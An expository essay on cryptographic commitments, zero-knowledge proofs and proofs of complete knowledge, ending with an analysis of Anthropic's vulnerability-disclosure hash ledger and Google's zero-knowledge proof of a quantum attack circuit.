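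The proof system may need a trusted setup. Mathew and colleagues use Groth16, whose keys come from secret random numbers that somebody has to delete afterwards. Anyone who kept those numbers could make convincing proofs of false scores. Mathew and colleagues assume the game's developer is honest, but point out that the developer could collude with a player. If many people create the keys together, one honest participant is enough, although nobody can check that any of them deleted their part. Other proof systems avoid the secret setup but may be slower.

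The proof has to be about the input the verifier meant. If a proof in Minesweeper didn't specify its square, the server could answer a question about one square with a true statement about another. In a spoken game, the host can mishear a digit, so Kocakir and Ugurdag suggest that the host read each guess back to the player.

When the secret is meant to describe something in the world, a proof can't show that the description is true. In *Bayesian Persuasion and Cryptography*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report, Azar (2026) considers a bank that commits to its balance sheet. Auditors have to establish that the figures are right, and cryptography only enforces what happens to the figures afterwards.

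If the rule involves chance, the prover mustn't control the random draw. In an example from Canetti and colleagues, the seller hides his price even from a buyer who gets the item. Suppose prices can range from 0 to 7 thousand and his is 6 thousand. The buyer pays 8 thousand with probability 6/8 and otherwise nothing, so she pays 6 thousand on average. The seller picks a random number from 0 to 7, say 3 (011 in binary), and commits to its digits. The buyer then announces her own random number, say 6 (110). Wherever her number has a 1, they flip the seller's digit, which turns 011 into 101, or 5. The seller proves that this hidden result is below his hidden price, so she pays 8 thousand without seeing either number. Neither of them could steer the result, because he committed before seeing her number and she chose hers without seeing his.

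Finally, the proved output has to be the action the prover actually takes. The Minesweeper game ensures this with a program on a blockchain (a shared public record) that updates the map only after checking the proof. In the number game the action is an announcement, so the player can compare it with the proved output herself. But a proof, like a commitment, doesn't stop the buyer from breaking her rule, so the seller may still want a deposit.

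### An agent that stops answering

These protocols don't force the prover to answer. Mathew and colleagues don't try to defend against a player who disconnects or refuses to continue, though they suggest that a game could declare a forfeit when a proof doesn't arrive in time. A host that is about to lose can go silent instead of proving +5, so the player knows only what the host must say if it answers.

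Selective silence does more damage when the rule involves chance. Azar's main example is a regulator who tests banks and tells depositors the results. Publishing every result could cause a run on a weak bank that might have survived, but publishing none would put no pressure on weak banks to improve. The best policy may be to announce results partly at random. Suppose that 80 out of 100 banks are sound, that the regulator always announces a "pass" for a sound bank, and that it tosses a coin to decide between "pass" and "fail" for a weak one. On average 90 banks pass, 80 of them sound, so a depositor who sees a pass can be about 89% confident that the bank is sound.

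Suppose the regulator sees each result before releasing it and can quietly draw again after a fail. Every bank eventually passes, so a pass leaves the depositor at 80%, where she started. Yet each pass could come with a valid proof that the regulator drew it according to the rule. Azar concludes that such certificates aren't enough and that the protocol must also hide the result from the regulator. In his version, the regulator sees the bank's condition and decides whether to continue. If the regulator continues, the protocol then draws the result and sends it to the depositor with a certificate, without showing it to the regulator. The regulator can still refuse to continue when a bank is weak, but depositors see the refusal, and it can't depend on the coin.

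Azar proves that this form of certified persuasion is equivalent in cryptographic power to secure two-party computation, which lets two parties compute any efficient function of their private inputs while each learns only their own output. The two are linked by random oblivious transfer, a protocol in which the sender gets two random strings and the receiver gets one of them, with its label, but the sender doesn't learn which.

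For one direction of the proof, suppose the "bank's condition" is a pair of random strings and the disclosure rule is to toss a coin to decide which string to show the depositor. Certified persuasion with this rule is random oblivious transfer.

For the other direction, the receiver must first be able to choose what she gets. Suppose the sender's random strings are 101 and 011, and the receiver holds the second. The sender has two messages, 110 and 001, and she wants the first. She asks him to swap them. He adds the second message to his first string and the first message to his second string, digit by digit without carrying, and sends the results, 100 and 101. She adds 011 to 101 and gets 110, the message she wanted. She can't read the other message without the string 101. He doesn't know which string she holds, so he can't tell from her request which message she chose. Goldreich, Micali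 and Wigderson, and later Kilian, showed that such transfers are enough to build any efficient two-party computation, including the one that draws the regulator's result.

The equivalence means that nobody can achieve this kind of persuasion with weaker tools than secure computation requires. An ordinary proof attached to a committed value is enough when the rule is deterministic, but not when the prover could see a random result before deciding whether to release it.

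### What true answers give away

A zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing beyond the statement it proves, but that statement may reveal a lot. In Kocakir and Ugurdag's simulations of an honest host, the player began with 27,216 possible numbers. The median number of candidates left was 3,864 after one answer, 542 after two, 53.5 after three, 5 after four and 1 after five. Proving each score in zero knowledge would not have slowed the player down, because the player learns the same scores either way.

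Information theory roughly explains why it takes about five answers. Identifying one number out of 27,216 takes 14.7 bits of information, each of which halves the candidates. According to Kocakir and Ugurdag, the score for the first guess supplies 3.06 bits on average. At that rate, 14.7 bits would take 4.8 answers.

An outcome can also reveal a secret other than the one in the commitment. Canetti and colleagues mention a seller who calculates his best price from his costs and his beliefs about what buyers will pay. Suppose each item costs him $4,000 and he believes a buyer's value is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $10,000. His expected profit at a price of p thousand dollars is proportional to (p − 4)(10 − p), which is highest at p = 7. A buyer who knows his beliefs and sees the $7,000 price can reverse the calculation to find his cost in thousands of dollars, 2 × 7 − 10 = 4.

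The commitment can also leak the secret if it is an unsalted hash, like the one the Minesweeper tutorial publishes. The tutorial's map has 50 squares and 8 mines, so a player who can compute a million of these hashes a second could try all of the roughly 537 million possible maps in nine minutes. The Mastermind game uses a salt, but under its instructions the two players generate it together. If the player knows the salt, she can hash all 256 possible codes and see which one matches.

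An action reveals nothing about the secret if every secret that is still possible would lead to it with the same probability. If the player repeats the guess 12385, the host can prove +4 again without revealing anything new. Once the buyer has proved that her limit is below 6 thousand, she can walk away from an offer of 8 thousand without revealing anything more. But in these cases the verifier could already have predicted the action. If he can't predict an action because it depends on the secret, seeing it rules out some secrets or makes them less likely.

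Limits on computing power allow an exception. Suppose a lottery organiser commits to a long random string and picks each winning ticket by hashing that string together with a public number she doesn't control, so nobody else can predict the winner. After enough draws, only one string may fit all the results, but nobody else can feasibly find it. The organiser can prove thousands of draws correct with the same secret, just as the owner of a private key can sign thousands of messages. This works because the secret is long and random and the rule scrambles it thoroughly. A price limit or a five-digit number has too few possible values, and a useful rule about prices can't scramble its inputs.

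Otherwise, the prover can reveal less by proving less. The buyer might prove only that she will refuse 6 thousand, instead of answering a series of offers that would reveal her limit. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* proposes something similar for court-ordered surveillance. Judges, police and companies would publish commitments to what they did and prove that their actions were consistent. Their statements could be more or less specific, depending on how much information the courts are willing to release.

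### Revealing a secret only to some agents

A useful proof usually gives something away, so an agent may want to reveal information only to someone who has promised not to exploit it. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) studies agents that can make such promises binding. In its main example, two countries are close to war over a territory, and country 1 doesn't know how strong country 2 is.

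For example, suppose the whole territory is worth 1 and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, whether or not it wins. Country 2 would win with probability 0.3 if it is weak and 0.7 if it is strong. After subtracting the loss from fighting, a weak country 2 expects 0.2 from war and a strong one expects 0.6, so each will accept any share at least that large. Country 1 thinks there is a 20% chance that country 2 is strong. If it offers 0.6, it avoids war for certain and keeps 0.4. If it offers 0.2, it keeps 0.8 when country 2 is weak and expects 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 from war when country 2 is strong, for an average of 0.68. Country 1 therefore offers 0.2, and a strong country 2 goes to war.

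Economists have found that under many conditions, agents who can prove their private information end up revealing all of it, because others assume the worst about anyone who stays silent. But a strong country 2 has reason not to invite inspectors, because they would also discover a weak point in its defences, which country 1 could then attack. Country 2 would gain little in return, since country 1 would offer it no more than the 0.6 it already expects from war.

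DiGiovanni and Clifton give each side a commitment device that can read the other side's device before it acts or reveals anything. Country 2's device can reveal its information only if country 1's device will respond with an agreed split and leave the weak point alone. A strong country 2 might get 0.7 and country 1 0.3, each 0.1 more than they would get from war. If country 1 submits any other device, country 2 reveals nothing and carries out a punishment.

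Their theorem shows that any feasible outcome can be an equilibrium with such devices if each agent expects at least as much as it could secure when the others punish it without revealing their information to it. In an equilibrium, no agent gains by switching devices on its own. An outcome is efficient if no agent could do better without another doing worse. The theorem covers every efficient outcome that meets the payoff condition, but also many inefficient ones, so it doesn't imply that the agents will reach a good outcome.

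A zero-knowledge proof might solve this problem more simply. If both countries trusted a committed record of country 2's forces, country 2 could prove that it was strong without revealing its weak point. But someone would have to make that record, and country 1 would have to believe it, which is the same difficulty as with the bank's balance sheet.

DiGiovanni and Clifton also show how computer programs could serve as the devices. Each program simulates the other to see whether it would cooperate. The simulated program starts its own simulation, which could go on forever, so each program cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ε. This makes it slightly exploitable, but an agent can gain at most u((1 − ε)⁻² − 1) by switching to another program, where u is the highest payoff in the game. With ε at 1%, that is about 2% of u.

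An agent that shares its source code may also reveal its private information. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the strategy and the private information in separate modules, or placing copies of the agents in a secure box, where they could inspect each other and report back only what the devices allow. The agent would also have to show that the shared code actually governs its behaviour, which DiGiovanni and Clifton list as an obstacle to using such devices in practice.

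## Does a passed proof show that this agent holds the secret?

A passed proof of knowledge shows that everyone and everything that helped produce the replies could together produce the secret. It doesn't show that the agent who delivered the replies, or any other single participant, could produce it alone. An extractor, the algorithm that recovers the secret by querying a successful prover, has to query everything that helps produce the replies, and the formal definition treats all of this as one machine. In practice, that machine may be an agent with a friend on the telephone, a person with a locked device, or several companies that don't trust each other.

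### Passing the questions on

Suppose Carol holds the exponent 7 behind the public value 13 in the earlier small group, and Dave tells a verifier that he holds it. Dave phones Carol during the test. She picks k = 3 and tells him to send 8. The verifier sends back the challenge 4, Dave reads it to Carol, and she tells him to reply 9. These are the numbers from the earlier example, so they pass the check and the verifier accepts Dave's claim.

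Dave has passed without the secret. He hasn't learned it by relaying the messages either, because anyone can make up a transcript like this one. The zero-knowledge property that protects Carol from the verifier also protects her from Dave. To recover the secret, an extractor would have to rewind Carol as well as Dave, because otherwise she would answer only one challenge for each k.

Carol may not know that she is helping Dave. He could run a website that asks her to prove her identity, then forward each message between her and the verifier. She can prevent this by hashing the name of the intended verifier into her proof, as in a digital signature, so that a proof made for Dave's website fails everywhere else. This doesn't help if Carol cooperates with Dave, because she will use whatever name he asks for.

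The verifier could put Dave in a shielded room or time his replies. Light travels about 300 metres in a microsecond, so a reply that arrives within a microsecond must have come from at most 150 metres away. *On Security of Systems Built on Blockchains* (Lizurej, 2024) mentions position-based cryptography, which uses the fixed speed of electromagnetic signals to identify users by their location. Timing can show that the holder is nearby, but Carol could be standing next to Dave. Over the Internet, timing shows much less, since light covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond and ordinary delays last many milliseconds.

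### Secrets that nobody can use freely

With Carol and Dave, at least one person had the secret. Two partners can also pass the test when neither of them has ever known it. The first picks the exponent 3 and publishes 2^3 = 8, and the second picks 4 and publishes 2^4 = 16. They multiply the two public values and get 128, which leaves 13 when divided by 23. The secret behind 13 is 3 + 4 = 7, but neither partner has told the other their share. They then take the test together:

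| | First partner | Second partner | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the secret | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Random number | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| First message | 2 | 4 | 2 × 4 = 8 |
| Reply to the challenge 4 | 1 + 4 × 3 = 13, which leaves 2 | 2 + 4 × 4 = 18, which leaves 7 | 2 + 7 = 9 |

The verifier sees the same 8, 4 and 9 that he saw when Carol supplied the answers. In a group of realistic size, neither partner could work out the other's share from these messages. This is a simple case of multiparty computation, which generalizes the secure two-party computation in Azar's result.

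A locked device can have the same effect. A trusted execution environment, such as Intel's SGX, is a protected part of a processor that runs a program without letting the computer's owner read or change the program's data. Some of these environments can produce an attestation, a signed statement of which program ran and what it output.

*Complete Knowledge*, by Kelkar, Babel and colleagues, calls a secret "encumbered" when a device or a group of other parties restricts how someone can use it. The paper's main example is an election in which Alice votes by signing a ballot with a private key.

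1. Alice loads a program into the protected part of her processor, and the program generates her voting key there. It will sign anything she asks for, except a ballot for anyone other than Bob.
2. The processor attests to the program, and Alice shows the attestation to Mallory, who wants Bob to win.
3. Mallory pays her. He knows that she can't use this key to vote for another candidate, because the key never leaves the device.

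The device prevents Alice from taking a vote buyer's money and then voting as she likes, but she gives up little else. She can still use the same key to authorise cryptocurrency payments, and Mallory never learns it. If the election's organisers ask her for an ordinary proof that she knows her voting key, she passes with the device's help.

Alice can still switch the device off, so Mallory can be sure only that any vote Alice casts will be for Bob. Kelkar and colleagues note that a network of these devices could make it more likely that her vote is cast. They also point out that encumbrance defeats voting schemes designed to resist bribery. Some of those schemes let a voter vote again in secret, but Alice's device won't sign a different ballot the second time. Others let her give the briber a fake key, but he can use the device to check which key is real.

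Encumbrance is practical with existing technology. *Liquefaction* (Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues, 2024) presents a cryptocurrency wallet platform that breaks the usual assumption that one person or organisation controls each private key.

The same kind of device can help a verifier who cares mainly about what an agent will do. Neither a commitment nor a proof could stop the buyer with a $5,000 limit from paying $6,000. But if her payment key were in a device that attested that it would never sign a payment above $5,000, the seller would know that she couldn't pay $6,000 with that key. She might have other money elsewhere, and she would lose free use of her key, but the device would give the seller better evidence about what she will do than a proof of knowledge would.

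### Bringing the secret into the open

Kelkar and colleagues say that a prover has complete knowledge of a secret if she can use it for any purpose, with no device or other party restricting her. Their proof of complete knowledge uses a physical extractor. The prover can pass only by using a particular local device, which must receive the secret over an unencrypted connection. She can therefore tap the connection and read the secret, even if it was encumbered before the test began.

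Kelkar and colleagues explain why she can't prove complete knowledge simply by sending the secret to the verifier. The message would normally be encrypted, and two partners could jointly compute the encrypted message without either of them seeing the whole secret. The verifier's own program might also be running in a locked device, in which case nobody could read the secret at either end.

In their first scheme, the local device is itself a trusted execution environment:

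1. The prover loads a small public program into the protected part of her processor.
2. She enters the public value and the secret.
3. The program checks that they match and outputs the public value with the word "exposed".
4. The processor signs this output, and she sends the signature to the verifier.

If the secret was in another locked device, it had to leave that device before step 2. The scheme assumes that nobody can run one protected environment inside another, since otherwise the outer environment could pass the secret to the inner one privately. If engineers can nest two environments but not three, the prover could run the program in the second layer instead.

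The verifier also has to trust the hardware. Researchers have found serious flaws in SGX that Intel later fixed, and anyone who breaks such a device may be able to forge its signature. Breaking a device doesn't necessarily release the encumbered secrets, because the person who breaks it may not be the one who needs a secret released.

The second scheme uses a mining chip, which is built to compute enormous numbers of hashes for cryptocurrencies such as Bitcoin. It combines a Schnorr proof with a puzzle:

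1. The prover sends the first message of a Schnorr proof, such as 8.
2. The verifier sends a random string and starts a clock.
3. The prover hashes the string with some text of her own to get a challenge, and works out the correct reply.
4. She gives the text and the reply to the chip. The chip hashes them together with one number after another, looking for a hash below a set threshold.
5. If no permitted number works, she changes her text. This gives her a new challenge and a new reply for the same first message, and she tries again.
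6. When the chip finds a solution, she sends it to the verifier, who checks the hash, the Schnorr reply and the time.

The threshold is low enough that the prover will almost certainly have to try several challenges. Suppose she gives the chip the reply 9 to challenge 4, and then the reply 1 to challenge 6. Anyone watching the connection can subtract, as the extractor did earlier, and find that the secret is 7. The verifier receives only one of the replies, so he doesn't learn the secret.

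Kelkar and colleagues built this with a Bitcoin miner several years old that cost them about $100 and computes 13 trillion hashes a second. The prover has 12 seconds for each of 12 rounds and must solve the puzzle in at least seven rounds. She may try about 1.1 trillion numbers with each challenge. This takes the miner 0.08 seconds and succeeds about 1.6% of the time. If she has only one challenge per round, her chance of passing is about one in six billion. An honest prover with the miner passes more than 99.9% of the time.

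This scheme assumes that mining chips accept only unencrypted input and that nobody can compute hashes nearly as fast in secret. A cheater with 10,000 fast processors running protected environments would pass less than once in 10,000 attempts. But each of those processors computes about 72 million hashes a second, so around 180,000 of them would match the old miner. A modern miner is about twelve times as fast and would leave a wider margin. A cheater could also rent many miners and give each a single challenge, but he would be relying on their owners never to compare what they received.

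The verifier in this system is a program on the Ethereum blockchain, which charges for computation in units called gas. Registering, starting and checking a mining proof takes about 8.1 million gas, or $125 at the October 2023 price Kelkar and colleagues give. They also wrote an Android app that uses the phone's protected hardware. The user types in her key, and the proof takes about 1.5 million gas, or $23. They consider this version less secure and recommend it for uses where failure would do little harm.

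Ciszewski, Dziembowski and colleagues (2025) demonstrate practical attacks on the mining scheme in *On the Pitfalls of Modeling Individual Knowledge*. The scheme's security proof treats a hash as a single step that needs the whole input at once, but real hash functions process a long input piece by piece. A cheater can therefore start a hash on one machine and finish it on another, which doesn't need the complete input. Ciszewski and colleagues propose modified versions that avoid this assumption, and a verifier shouldn't rely on the mining scheme without such a repair. The attacks don't affect the version that uses protected hardware, because it has no puzzle.

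### Making joint computation too slow

Lizurej describes a similar approach called individual cryptography, which he worked on with Stefan Dziembowski and Sebastian Faust. It distinguishes fast hashes, which one machine computes in the open, from slow hashes, which several parties compute jointly or a locked device computes in private. Whoever computes a fast hash can see its input. A cheating group can compute any feasible number of fast hashes, but only a limited number of slow ones during the test.

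The prover must find a number W that leads to a hash starting with a given number of zeros. She hashes W with the verifier's random challenge, hashes the result with the first block of the secret, hashes that result with the second block, and so on through the last block. Most numbers fail, so she has to repeat this many times, and a group that used only slow hashes would reach its limit on slow hashes.

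Two partners who each hold one block of a two-block secret could still cheat. The first would compute her part for millions of numbers and send all the results to the second in one large message. The second would then complete the hashes and look for a winning one. To prevent this, each attempt must run through the whole secret many times. If the partners can exchange messages at most 1,000 times before the deadline, 1,001 runs are enough. Lizurej considers 1,000 exchanges a second a reasonable limit for machines connected over the Internet.

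In the basic version of this protocol, the verifier already knows the secret and checks only that the prover has all of it on one machine. That would suit a company checking whether a customer has shared her password, but not a player who wants to know whether a host has a number. Lizurej also outlines a way to make the protocol zero-knowledge.

Both approaches require a huge number of hashes, so they need mining hardware. *SPoCK* (D'Antona, Hoffmann and Pietrzak, 2026) reduces the number by making the prover compute the hashes in sequence, each depending on the result of an earlier one. Thousands of extra processors then give a cheater little advantage. Joint computation also becomes very slow, because the parties must repeatedly wait for each other's messages. If every joint hash took one exchange of 20 milliseconds, a sequence of a million would take more than five hours, while a laptop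 that computes a million hashes a second would finish in one second.

Kelkar and colleagues had considered sequential work but saw that a locked device could compute the steps that involve the secret and leave the rest to a faster machine outside. D'Antona and colleagues embed Kelkar and colleagues' proof in an existing method for proving that someone has done a long sequential computation. They say that honest provers might be able to use standard hardware. They also propose a variant that needs a lot of memory throughout, which makes it harder to run in a trusted execution environment.

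### Connecting the secret to one agent

Even a perfect proof of complete knowledge doesn't rule out relaying. Carol could run the mining chip at home while Dave passed messages between her and the verifier. Kelkar and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs guarantee only that "some entity" has complete knowledge. That entity is whoever can watch the connection to the device. If a prover hires someone else's miner, the miner's owner can read the secret, but the prover may not be able to.

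They argue that this is enough to discourage bribery because a voter whose key also controls her money won't want to expose it to a stranger's machine. The argument holds only if the briber can't detect whether she has read the key. If he could, he might pay only voters who hadn't read their keys. Those voters could still recover their keys but would have a reason not to.

The verifier can connect a secret with a particular agent by asking for proof of two secrets at once. Suppose Dave has a private key that everyone associates with him, perhaps because it controls his bank account. The verifier asks for a proof of complete knowledge of Dave's key and Carol's secret joined into one string. Dave and Carol could compute an ordinary proof of both jointly without learning each other's secrets. A proof of complete knowledge requires both secrets to pass over the same open connection, so either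 Carol has to trust Dave with her secret or Dave has to trust her with his bank account. Kelkar and colleagues call this key-coupling. They suggest it for cases such as showing a tax authority that money moved between two accounts stayed with the same owner.

Fuchsbauer, Garimidi and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Delegatable Commitments*, apply a similar deterrent to commitments. An agent can normally have someone else choose a value, commit to it and later open the commitment. This is a problem when a network pays people to store data and accepts a commitment to the data as evidence, because a participant could outsource the job and still collect the payment. In a non-delegatable commitment, the committer needs a private key to form the commitment, and a committer who delegates the work necessarily leaks that key. If the key is valuable, the committer has a strong reason to do the work herself,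 although the risk may not deter her if she trusts her helper completely.

### Claims about not having a secret

All these proofs show that someone has at least a certain ability, but it is harder to show that an agent lacks one. Suppose two agents run the same program on the same inputs, but one also has a copy of a secret in a file the program never opens. Both are equally likely to send any given series of messages, so no verifier can tell them apart by their messages, however long the conversation lasts.

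Although an agent without the secret will usually fail a good test, failure doesn't show that the agent lacks the secret, because it could have failed on purpose. An extractor doesn't help, because it recovers the secret from successful answers. To get evidence that an agent lacks the secret, a verifier needs to know something about the agent's hardware, its surroundings or where the secret came from.

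A verifier has reason to believe that nobody else has a copy of a key if a tamper-resistant device generates the key and attests that its program never outputs it. He still has to trust that the manufacturer kept no backdoor and that nobody has broken the device's security. But complete knowledge requires the opposite, and once a secret has crossed an open connection, its holder can no longer show that she didn't copy it. A verifier can have evidence that an agent uses a key freely or that the key has never left one device, but it is hard to see how he could have both.

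A complete-knowledge proof shows that at least one entity has the whole key, but others may have it too. One of Kelkar and colleagues' applications therefore seems to promise too much. They propose digital tokens that only owners who have passed the proof can hold, and say that a single entity would then control each token at all times. An owner who can read her key can give a copy to a friend, though she would have to trust the friend not to take the token.

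A claim that an agent has deleted a secret means that no copy is left, including any the agent made earlier. Kelkar and colleagues note that a proof of complete knowledge never expires, because it remains true that someone exposed the secret. But since an old proof is about a past event, it doesn't show whether the prover still has the secret.

A verifier can check that a device has erased its memory if he knows exactly how much memory it has and can cut it off from the outside world. He fills the memory with random data and then asks for all of it back. To keep a 128-bit secret, the device would have to discard 128 bits of the random data and guess them later, with a 1 in 2^128 chance of success. The test would fail if the device had a hidden memory card or if the agent had already sent a copy of the secret elsewhere. Because nobody can copy an unknown quantum state perfectly, cryptographers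 have also been able to design quantum encryption that lets a recipient prove she has deleted a message she hasn't yet decrypted, though it can't show that she has forgotten something she has already read.

An agent can sometimes show that it doesn't know a value by revealing how the value was generated. For example, when the parties to a Pedersen commitment derive h by hashing a public phrase, they have good reason to believe nobody knows h's discrete logarithm. This works for a fresh random value but not for something the agent might have learned beforehand, such as a rival's bid.

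Hardware can also provide evidence that an agent was unable to do something, which can harm other people. Messaging services such as Signal give both parties enough key material to forge a record of their conversation, so neither can use the record to prove to an outsider what the other wrote. Kelkar and colleagues describe an attack in which Alice generates her key inside a locked device that prevents her from using it to forge messages from Bob. She can then show a judge that she couldn't have made up the record, and Bob loses his protection without noticing. One countermeasure is for Alice's hardware to attest that her key is in ordinary memory, where she could use it to forge messages, but Bob would have to ask for this before writing anything he might want to deny.

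## What happened when companies used these methods on real secrets?

In 2026, two companies used these methods to announce that they held secrets that could help criminals. Anthropic published commitments to thousands of reports about security flaws in software. Google published a zero-knowledge proof that it had an unusually efficient design for a future attack on the keys that protect Bitcoin and many other systems.

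### A ledger of sealed reports

Anthropic uses its Claude models to look for security flaws in open-source software and reports them to the people who maintain each project. Publishing the details of a flaw before they have fixed it would help attackers. In April, Anthropic said that over 99% of the flaws its new Mythos model had found were still unpatched, and that it would be irresponsible to describe them.

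In May, the company began publishing a ledger of commitments instead. Each entry is the hash of one report. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) describes the report as a structured text file that includes the project's name, the type and location of the bug, a description, steps to reproduce it, severity ratings, and the hash of a separate file that demonstrates the flaw. Anthropic hashes the whole report with SHA-3-512, which produces 512 bits. Because every field has a label, nobody can later move the boundary between two values, as the buyer could when she turned a price of 900 into 9000.

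The public sees more of an entry as it moves through three stages:

| Stage | What the ledger shows |
|---|---|
| Before Anthropic tells the maintainers | The hash and a commitment date |
| After it sends them the report | Also the status, the severity ratings and the date of discovery |
| After the disclosure window closes | Also the identifier, the project and the type of bug, usually with the full file |

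To check an opened entry, a reader downloads the file, computes its SHA-3-512 hash and compares it with the one in the ledger. If they match, Anthropic had written that exact report by the time it published the hash. The file also contains the severity ratings from the time of the commitment, so the company can't quietly improve its early judgements. If an outside firm later revises a rating, the public page shows both.

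An entry is of little use to readers until Anthropic opens it. In June, Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* found ten entries still closed after the company's stated 90-day limit, although its policy allowed exceptions. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens the limit to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 days for others. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026), the company plans to introduce the 30-day limit in January 2027.

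### Hiding without a salt

The fields that Anthropic lists don't include a salt. Without one, anyone could recover a five-digit number from its hash by trying every possibility, but a report is much harder to guess. To check a guess, someone who suspects a particular flaw in a particular program would have to reproduce the title, description and instructions exactly, along with the hash of a demonstration file they have never seen.

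The secrecy therefore depends on no outsider having the text. Anyone who obtained a leaked copy of the file could hash it, find the matching entry and confirm that the report was genuine. The entry's status would also show whether the maintainers knew about the flaw yet, which would be useful to an attacker.

A leak could be enough even if it included everything except the identifier. The identifiers on the dashboard end in eight letters and digits, so there are at most 36^8, or about 2.8 trillion, of them. At a million hashes a second, the thief could try them all in about 33 days. Adding a field with 128 random bits would prevent these attacks as long as it didn't leak with the rest of the file.

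### What an unopened entry leaves unproved

When the ledger was new, Anthropic said the hashes could prove a finding's "existence and commitment date" without revealing its content. Anthropic's *Disclosure ledger* described a hash as "proof of possession". Both descriptions claim too much, because a false report also has a hash, and 128 random hexadecimal characters would look the same as a real hash. The dashboard now says only that readers can check details published later against the hashes.

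The commitment date is especially weak evidence. According to Anthropic (2026), it comes from the company's own records and can be earlier than the day the company computed the hash or first listed it. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reported in September that the ledger had received only two bulk updates, and that its opening dates weren't the days the entries actually opened. A reader can be sure that a hash existed by a certain day only if somebody independent saved a copy. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a message posted to a public mailing list on 23 May, described the new ledger when it had up to 1,611 entries. The message is independent evidence that a ledger of that size existed, but it doesn't contain the hashes.

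Dates matter because other people are looking for the same flaws. Garrity found 18 opened entries for flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. In June, Garrity also mentioned a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL that another firm, AISLE, had found and provided a fix for well before Anthropic reported it. If two firms both claimed to have found a flaw first, a date from one firm's own records wouldn't settle the dispute.

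An unopened hash also doesn't show that a flaw is new, or even that the ledger lists it only once. Two reports of the same bug have unrelated hashes, so a reader who counts entries will count the bug twice. In September, Garrity counted 2,736 entries, of which Anthropic had marked only two as duplicates. By November the ledger had 7,349 entries, and VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted about 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn entries, together 28% of the ledger.

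The update of 2 November also lowered three of Anthropic's totals, including the number of flaws it had reported to maintainers. The company explained that many of the reported findings duplicated its other findings. It deserves some credit for saying so, because nobody could have discovered the error from the hashes.

A withdrawn entry may not be a mistake, because Anthropic also withdraws an entry when it edits the report, which changes the hash. The ledger never removes a hash, so readers would notice if the company committed to many versions and opened only the best one. But if the company withdraws an entry before opening it, readers will only ever see a hash and a date, and they can't tell whether the entry contained a spelling mistake or a false alarm.

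The ledger is also hard to audit because most of its entries are still closed. VulnCheck, the security company where Garrity works, found 217 entries marked as fixed, while Anthropic's dashboard for the same update lists 629 findings as patched by maintainers. An outsider can't match the two totals flaw by flaw. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared VulnCheck's criticism with the dashboard and concluded that some of the criticism was justified but some relied on a reading the figures don't support.

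### Outside firms that see the reports

Anthropic has engaged six security firms to review findings before it reports them. The firms try to reproduce each flaw, decide whether it is real, rate its severity and write the report for the maintainers. By November they had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%. Their reviews provide evidence about the flaws themselves, which a hash can't, but they had covered only about one in six of the 37,966 candidates the models had produced. Of the 5,087 findings that had reached maintainers, 3,225 had been sent without this review.

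The 94.2% also includes real bugs that somebody had already reported and bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix. Maintainers can be harder to convince. Garrity cites Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer program curl. Of five findings Stenberg received, three were false alarms, one was a harmless bug and one was a real vulnerability. VulnCheck later counted 19 rejections among 34 published reports to curl.

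Claude's severity ratings tend to fall when people examine them. The firms agreed with Claude on 88% of the ledger findings they rated, but they rated only 170 of Claude's 302 "critical" flaws as critical. In September, Garrity compared ratings for findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude had rated 91.5% of them critical or high, while the maintainers had given 51.3% those ratings.

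In June, the security expert Bruce Schneier objected to the lack of detail, writing in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that it was a big problem that the company "just says 'trust us'". This criticism still seems fair for closed entries, although readers can now also consider statements from six firms that have seen some of the reports.

A zero-knowledge proof could in principle do more than a hash. A company could prove that it knows an input that crashes a particular program, without revealing the input. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) note in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* that researchers had tested such proofs on flaws that were already public. Their team at Google, with co-authors from two universities and the Ethereum Foundation, applied the idea to a new attack.

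### Google's hidden circuit

The target is elliptic-curve cryptography, which uses points on a curve instead of remainders. Adding two points gives a third. The private key is a number k, and the public key is the point you get by adding k copies of a fixed starting point. Finding k from the public key is a discrete logarithm problem, like the earlier one with powers of 2, and a large quantum computer could solve it with an algorithm that Peter Shor published in 1994.

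The size of the computer needed depends on the circuit, the list of operations it performs on its quantum bits, or qubits. The most resource-intensive common operation is the Toffoli gate, which flips one bit if two others are both 1. Babbush and colleagues say they have one circuit that breaks a 256-bit key with at most 1,200 error-corrected qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and another with at most 1,450 qubits and 70 million gates. The earlier design with the fewest Toffoli gates needed about 200 million and roughly twice as many qubits. Babbush and colleagues estimate that a machine with under half a million physical qubits, which nobody has built, could recover a private key about nine minutes after receiving the public key.

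They didn't publish the circuits. Instead, they wrote a public program that takes a secret circuit file as its input and does the following:

1. It computes the SHA-256 hash of the circuit and publishes it as a commitment.
2. It feeds the circuit into another hash function to generate 9,024 pseudo-random test inputs.
3. It simulates the circuit on each input and checks the answer.
4. It counts the operations, the qubits and the average number of Toffoli gates, and checks that they are within the stated limits.

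Google ran this program inside SP1, a tool that turns the run of an ordinary program into a proof. Anyone can use the proof to check that Google had a file on which the program finished without an error. Ordinary computers can't simulate most large quantum circuits, so Google restricted its circuits to a kind they can simulate.

Step 2 is a version of the Fiat–Shamir method. If Google had chosen the tests itself, it could have picked ones its circuit passed. In step 2, any change to the circuit also changes the tests. A circuit that was wrong on more than 1% of inputs would pass all 9,024 tests with a probability of at most 0.99^9024, or about 1 in 2^130. A cheater therefore couldn't realistically keep making small changes until one version passed.

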